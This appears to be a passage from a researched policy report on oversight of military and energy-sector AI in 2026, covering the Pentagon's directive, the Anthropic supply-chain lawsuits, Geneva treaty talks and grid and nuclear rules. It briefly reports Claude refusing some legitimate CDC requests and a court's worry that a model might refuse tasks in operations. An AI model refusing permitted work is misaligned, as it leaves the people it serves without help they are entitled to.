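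Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June that such a short deadline raised serious doubts about whether anyone had studied the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and wanted an answer by 26 June. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the text was written to accommodate new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

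Horowitz's argument is plausible, because soldiers have every reason to reject a weapon that might fire on them. But they had the same reason before 2003, and nobody fixed the Patriot's known trouble with identifying friendly aircraft.

### The Senate's draft rules

Congress could give these rules the force of law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual legislation that sets military policy. The draft largely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. According to Liang, the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its supporters were not trying to stop the technology.

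The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions. People must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records would have helped the investigation of the Minab strike. The supervision condition is harder to meet for drones built to keep operating when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

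Another clause would extend the standard beyond weapons. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement. The draft doesn't specify what that judgement would involve in practice, so an officer who approves a list of targets after 20 seconds per name could claim to have exercised it.

The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. Like the narrower international pledges, the ban would not cover AI used for warning or advice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt it.

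The draft would also create a central store of reports on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, and the Pentagon could learn from them before anyone died. Another provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding skills that troops need, as some evidence suggests it is among doctors.

Writing the senior review into law would matter more than any new wording, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a legal requirement. Enforcing the rules also takes staff. The draft has the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

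None of these rules was in force in early December 2026. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, leaving it to work out the details. In the autumn, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the contents of the final bill as still open, at least for the Senate's proposed robotics command, as did early December reports on the command. There was also no public sign by then that the two chambers had agreed on the AI rules.

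### Is delay the greater risk?

The administration argues that slow oversight leads to deaths and helps rivals. In a January speech, Hegseth called it unacceptable that Pentagon staff and committees work in cycles of "months and years". NSPM-11 similarly blames the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations for keeping advanced technology from the troops.

The argument is strongest for defences against drones, because drones can kill soldiers while a working system sits unused. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of such defences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish a review within ten days of getting the information they need, and that one service may not repeat another's safety review for the same use unless something important has changed. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk,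 officials must grant interim approval while others finish the paperwork. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these systems.

Whether a faster review is better depends on what it might miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people die in every month without a new defence and that one system in ten has a hidden fault. A six-month review always finds the fault, and a ten-day review finds it half the time.

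| If the fault would kill | Six-month review saves, on average | Ten-day review saves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 2 lives, at a cost of 12 | 1 life, at a cost of about 0.7 |
| 300 people | 30 lives, at a cost of 12 | 15 lives, at a cost of about 0.7 |

In the first row, only the short review is worth doing. In the second, where the fault might bring down an airliner, the long review saves a net 18 lives, compared with about 14 for the short one. So Hegseth can be right about a small jammer but wrong about a missile battery near an airport. When software won't be used in combat for a year, the delay from a review causes hardly any deaths, so it is a poor reason to skip the review.

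Critics answer that rushing AI into use can weaken the military as well as endanger civilians. In his letter, Gallego warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an allied government to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this might try to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that people should treat responsible AI and AI that works in operations as the same thing, because testing teaches troops what a system can and cannot do.

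The Pentagon once argued the same. Its 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops hesitate to use tools they don't trust. This is plausible, but the audit contains no evidence that projects with better oversight reached the troops sooner. The misplaced trust in Maven before the Minab strike also suggests that troops may adopt a tool quickly without knowing its limits.

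A push for speed can also change which decisions officials have to justify. Under the September memo, anyone who rejects a request for a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. An official with doubts but no proof would find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

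## What limits come from AI companies and international agreements?

The Pentagon can rewrite most of its AI rules on its own, but it has less power over the companies that supply its models and over other governments. Companies can refuse to sell their models for certain uses, and governments can agree on international law. In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of its models, and the Pentagon barred the company from its contracts. In November, about 100 countries asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but secured only two more years of talks.

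### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

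In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later observed that this second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

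Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court that month, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

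### Who should set the terms?

The government argues first that decisions about how the country fights belong to the president, who is elected by voters and answers to them, rather than to the unelected managers of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time for any exception to one of the two limits, which an officer under missile attack would not have time to do.

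The government also argues that military tools must work when troops need them. If a model refuses a task during an operation, people may die. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that his company knew how its models fail. Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed the four exercises in which Claude models attacked real computer systems, and these give his argument some support. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to stay within the law would leave a gap, because existing law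 was not written for what AI can do. It also claimed a right to set its own terms and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides have a point. A manufacturer may know that its product is unfit for a task, and a government should not depend in wartime on a supplier that might object. The Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying from another supplier, which Lin confirmed it was free to do. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon could also punish the company.

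It is less clear whether the Pentagon wanted to do what Anthropic had forbidden. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the military little at the time. But two months later the Pentagon raised the possibility of "completely autonomous systems" in its targeting doctrine, so it may have wanted to keep that option.

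### Why two courts reached opposite results

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two courts were applying different laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
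| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Did the court require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly, and the government no longer relied on its earlier warning that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

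The appeals court found that "manipulate" in § 4713 does not imply bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges focused on what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. In their view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, was enough to count as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reports.

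A small amount of evidence supported that fear. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but the appeals court thought the episode had left the military unsure whether the model would perform.

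Lin and Katsas also disagreed about the government's motive, and the differences between the two laws do not explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors cannot use it in Pentagon work that the order covers. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban, which would stop civilian agencies from using Claude and military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

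Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies will not build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not publicly ruled on the request by early December.

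If the September ruling stands, a company will face more legal risk for training a limit into its model than for writing one into a contract it cannot enforce, even though the trained limit is more likely to work. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that contractors would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### What other suppliers accepted

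Other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI did so in February.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted all lawful purposes but published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the clause adds little to existing rules. OpenAI replied that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if the Pentagon later loosens them. The company also keeps its models in the cloud, under its own safety systems, instead of installing them on weapons. That is a firmer limit than the clause, although a cloud model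 could still choose targets for a weapon with a data link. Amodei, a competitor, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.

Google reportedly agreed in April to let its AI be used in classified work for "any lawful government purpose." Under the reported terms, the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto. The year before, Google had withdrawn a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

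A company's refusal stops the military only if every other capable supplier refuses too. If five suppliers each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. A single refusal can still delay the military or deny it the best model. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks collapsed, which suggests that replacing them quickly was difficult.

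Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, makes it harder for companies to refuse. It tells agencies to include contract clauses ensuring that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)). The clause on disabling has a sound purpose, because if a supplier could switch off its systems, anyone who hacked the supplier could disarm its customers. But it could also prevent a supplier from withdrawing a model after discovering a dangerous fault.

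### What the law of war already requires

The law of armed conflict applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions, including checking the target. UN investigators found that American forces had neglected this duty at Minab.

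Like Directive 3000.09, these rules do not require a person to approve each attack. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict all others. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the ICRC's latest appeal.

| System | Under existing law | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that selects people by itself | Lawful if it can be used in a way that spares civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Banned |
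| Drone swarm whose choice of targets nobody can predict | Probably unlawful, but a government can dispute this | Banned |
| Supervised air defence against missiles | Lawful with precautions | Allowed, with limits |
| Software that recommends targets | Any strike must obey the law | Not covered, unless it is part of an autonomous weapon |

A treaty would therefore replace some case-by-case judgements with fixed rules, which are easier to teach and harder to dispute. It would probably not have covered Maven's role in the Minab strike, because people approved it.

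### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

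At the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

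Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed that a group of experts would "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" that leaves a treaty possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the consensus rule allows the states that blocked a treaty in November to do so again in 2028.

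Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by striking more precisely. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many supporters want in a treaty. In earlier rounds it argued that the term has no legal basis and politicises the talks, and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. The phrase is vague, though no vaguer than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". A treaty could avoid the problem by limiting targets, areas and times of operation.

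Supporters point out that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Many of them also have little to lose, because they do not build advanced autonomous weapons but could be attacked with them.

Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and several European countries began leaving the landmine ban in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still pressure arms companies and non-members' allies, but it would not directly bind the countries most likely to use the weapons on a large scale.

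### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI beyond weapons, including decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks largely leave out. Their declarations are not binding, yet support from the major powers has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number, but not China, endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

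### How could anyone check?

Arms control inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No such measurement shows whether a drone will wait for its operator's approval, and methods for reading the internal workings of neural networks cannot yet provide conclusive evidence.

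Verifying a software limit would take at least four steps. The owner would have to register the permitted program, for example by giving inspectors its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Secure hardware would have to prove that each weapon runs that program. Inspectors would need evidence that the program behaves as the owner promised, since a hash shows only that nobody has changed it. Finally, the limit would have to stay in place after the inspectors left.

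Random inspections can help with the second step. If a country secretly removed the limit from 5% of its drones, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a country could pass every inspection and then remove the limit from all its drones with a software update on the first day of a war. An army would also be as reluctant to show a rival its target-recognition software as its missile-warning systems.

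Sealed records would avoid part of this problem. Each weapon could store an encrypted, tamper-evident log of who selected a target and when, which investigators would open only after a disputed strike. The log would not prevent a violation, and a weapon that explodes would have to transmit its log first, which jamming could stop. Governments could also regulate features that inspectors can see, such as a working link to an operator, though a link does not prove that anyone uses it.

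Some treaties have no inspections. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have used them widely since. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. Such bans seem to work best when cheating brings little advantage. That is a reason to start by banning weapons that seek out and attack people, which many armies say they do not want, rather than anti-missile defences, which they consider essential.

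## What oversight applies to AI in the energy sector?

Energy companies answer to outside regulators, who can fine them and order a nuclear plant to shut down. Few of these regulators' rules mention AI, but a rule written for people or relays can still prohibit an AI system from taking over an operator's decision. Other rules allow the takeover or don't cover it.

### Reliability standards for the American grid

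After the 2003 blackout, the United States made grid reliability standards mandatory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, drafts them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards cover the high-voltage grid, while states oversee most local networks.

None of the standards in force sets special conditions for AI that makes operating decisions. The closest to a ban on replacing people is PER-003, which requires grid operators to staff their control rooms with NERC-certified people. A company that let software run its control room without them would violate the standard. But certified staff who accept every plan the software proposes would comply, because the standard doesn't cover how they make decisions.

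PRC-012 is a bigger obstacle. It governs remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a power plant or rearranging lines. Before a scheme goes into service, its owner must send the design to the regional reliability coordinator and fix any problems the reviewers find. A learned program that switched lines by itself would probably need this review, though its owner could argue that the standard doesn't apply because nobody predetermined the conditions the program responds to.

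TOP-010 requires control rooms to have a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software stops working, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, leaving its operators unaware of problems on the grid. Such a monitor might detect that an AI assistant had crashed, but not that a running assistant had left an important alarm out of its summary.

NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to control access to important computers and record changes to them. Companies may struggle to comply if their AI models change often or run with little human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Even companies that comply may not notice when an AI tool starts behaving differently. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a supplier's update can change a tool's behavior without altering the configuration the utility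 has on record. The standards mainly protect equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A utility could argue that an AI tool that only gives advice doesn't qualify, since a person has to act on the advice.

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations is voluntary guidance. The American Public Power Association reports that it describes a surge of new AI products and an increasingly complex grid. Slides from Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, describe AI as applied statistics that "supports human decisions". This fits most of today's tools, but not a system that makes the decision itself. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control systems, but its principles are also voluntary. Wills summarises them for the industry in *CISA’s AI Guidance to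 Power Plants*.

The first mandatory grid standards prompted by AI will regulate it as a user of electricity. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to propose rules by the end of the year for data centres and similar users, which can change their demand almost instantly (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC sent FERC a proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). Although both organisations considered the problem urgent, the proposal came 27 months after NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, enough time for AI companies to release several generations of models.

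### Nuclear plants

An American reactor licence is the strongest barrier to machine control in the energy sector. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) long-standing rules for today's plants, only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and one must be present whenever the reactor is running. The systems that shut the reactor down must be separate enough from the ordinary controls to work even if those fail. A plant can make minor changes without NRC approval, but not changes that could make safety equipment fail in a way nobody has analysed. A controller based on machine learning would probably need approval for that reason.

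In its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027, the NRC sorted uses of AI by how much the machine decides. The last column shows how the rules above apply to each level.

| Level | Who decides | Likely effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | Permit it |
| 1, "insight" | People, with AI help that doesn't affect safety or control | Permit it |
| 2, "collaboration" | People, who check AI recommendations that could affect safety | Permit it, in some cases only after NRC review |
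| 3, "operation" | AI, with a person supervising | Stop it unless the NRC approves the change |
| 4, "fully autonomous" | AI alone | Stop it, because an operator must be at the controls |

The levels help the NRC prepare for applications but do not permit or forbid anything. The agency reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2024, and in November 2026 it still described its existing framework on its website as "generally sufficient", with some gaps. On the site, the NRC now refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term it adopted after an executive order in September, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026).

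Nuclear Engineering International reports that one gap in the guides concerns keeping control rooms habitable, with clean air and low radiation. This guidance assumes that people run the plant. If AI ran a plant alone, the guidance might have to concentrate on protecting equipment instead. Another gap concerns periodic testing and monitoring, which matter more for a system that changes with retraining.

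The NRC may yet write more specific rules for AI. Matt Dennis, one of its senior data scientists, said it was considering more concise requirements, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). A session at the agency's March 2026 conference proposed that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries", according to *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026). Neither gives a reactor permission to run itself, but the regulatory barrier to that may weaken because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

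In a joint paper, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators called AI's rapid pace "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical way of making changes, MeriTalk reports. This slowness helps protect reactors because it gives engineers time to find faults before a new system controls anything.

### New York asks where the AI is

State regulators are only starting to find out where utilities use AI. Mondaq reported that in August 2026 no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened an inquiry. On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

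New York regulators have ordered utilities to list every use of AI and hand over their policies for governing it, Utility Dive reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks. Although the headline calls this an audit, it is an order to disclose and contains no findings about any particular system. The regulators are worried about false outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and they admit that the extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear". They will use the answers to decide which rules they need.

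The order's definition of AI includes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so it covers advisory software, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not. Read literally, the definition might even cover an ordinary protection relay, so two utilities could return very different lists. The inquiry does not cover the statewide grid operator, NYISO, which FERC regulates.

The order doesn't stop or permit anything yet, but it makes regulators less likely to miss an AI system in a control room. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator for a similar review. They want to know how much human oversight each system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Regulators would learn more from a record of how often staff overrule the software than from a promise that a person approves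 every action.

Advocates of new grid technology say years of rejections by regulators have discouraged utilities from pursuing it, according to *AI could make power grid more efficient* (Colman, 2026), an article about tools for preventing wildfires. State commissions can block a tool by refusing to let a utility charge customers for it. But a decision about cost is a poor substitute for a safety review, because it can block a useful tool and allow a cheap, unreliable one.

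### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with AI oversight more directly than the American grid standards do. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they should be made aware of automation bias. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

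These duties allow a machine to decide as long as a person can intervene, which amounts to a human on the loop. A stop button is useful if software is slowly misjudging a line's load, but it would not have helped in the Iberian blackout, which spread too fast for people to intervene.

The definition of a safety component may also leave out some of the most powerful systems. An explanatory passage in the Act describes such components in infrastructure as systems that protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A machine-learning program that detects overheating in a substation would probably qualify. Software that sets the output of every power plant might not, because the grid needs that function to run. Suppliers of high-risk electricity systems also assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the software before they sell it.

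The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not cover a system already in use unless its design changes significantly. A utility that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the duties.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Utilities can argue that they don't need special rules for AI. National Grid came close to saying so in its response to New York's order. According to WXXI News, it promised to provide the inventory and said it already had policies and controls to comply with all legal requirements.

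The argument has strengths. A power line's load limit applies whether a person or a program chose the flow, and the company is responsible either way. Rules about results also don't go out of date with each new model, and they let a company replace a crude written rule with a better one that a model has learned. In the case of nuclear plants, the NRC's review supports the argument.

The table tests it on five hypothetical American systems.

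| AI system | Most relevant rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller that adjusts a reactor's power | NRC licence | Stops it unless the NRC approves |
| Learned program that rearranges transmission lines by itself | PRC-012 | Stops it until it passes review, if it counts as a remedial action scheme |
| Assistant whose plans the control room operator always accepts | PER-003 | Permits it |
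| The same assistant after its supplier retrains it | Cybersecurity standards | May miss the change |
| One program that runs 100,000 home heat pumps | No NERC standard | Misses it |

Existing rules work best where a regulator must approve a design before anyone uses it, and worst for AI advice, model retraining and large numbers of small devices. Penalties for bad results don't fully close these gaps, because they apply only after a failure such as a blackout.

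Penalties also depend on finding out what went wrong. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If this judgement is right, an inquiry like the one in 2003 could fail to explain a decision that led to a blackout.

Many utilities seem to accept that oversight of AI has gaps. In August 2026 the research institute EPRI started SAFERai.power, which will produce a risk framework covering failure modes and levels of autonomy. It will also produce a free assessment tool, which EPRI (2026) announced as a way to judge whether AI is ready for use. The founding members include Con Edison, Duke Energy and NERC, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also members, so companies that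 sell AI are helping to decide how it is assessed. No utility has to use the framework or the tool.

NERC could close some of the gaps without a new law. It could require companies to treat a retrained model as a change to the computer that runs it, and to record what the software recommended and what the operator did. The heat pumps are harder to regulate because they belong to customers and no single regulator oversees them.

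### Energy and the military compared

The Pentagon writes its own rules on autonomous weapons, decides which weapons the rules cover and can waive many of the requirements. In the energy sector, separate organisations handle most of these tasks. The separation isn't complete, since the industry votes on NERC's standards before FERC reviews them, but a utility cannot exempt itself from a standard on grounds of urgency.

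Investigations of failures in the energy sector are also more public. Anyone can read what investigators found about Three Mile Island, the 2003 blackout and the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal, down to the settings of individual devices. The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab strike. It has a better reason for secrecy than a utility does, because an enemy could exploit a detailed account of how American targeting fails. But outside investigators with security clearances could protect that information, so the need for secrecy does not justify letting the department investigate itself.

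The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons and a new review after substantial changes. No American grid standard requires the same for a learned controller. The rules in both sectors are weakest for software that only recommends actions. The EU's AI Act could cover some of that software in the energy sector, but it excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

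Outside regulators can also lose their independence. An opinion article in Fierce Network argues that the future of nuclear energy depends on whether the NRC "can still say 'no'". It criticises the agency for having treated AI as just another software component, and welcomes signs that the agency's thinking is changing.
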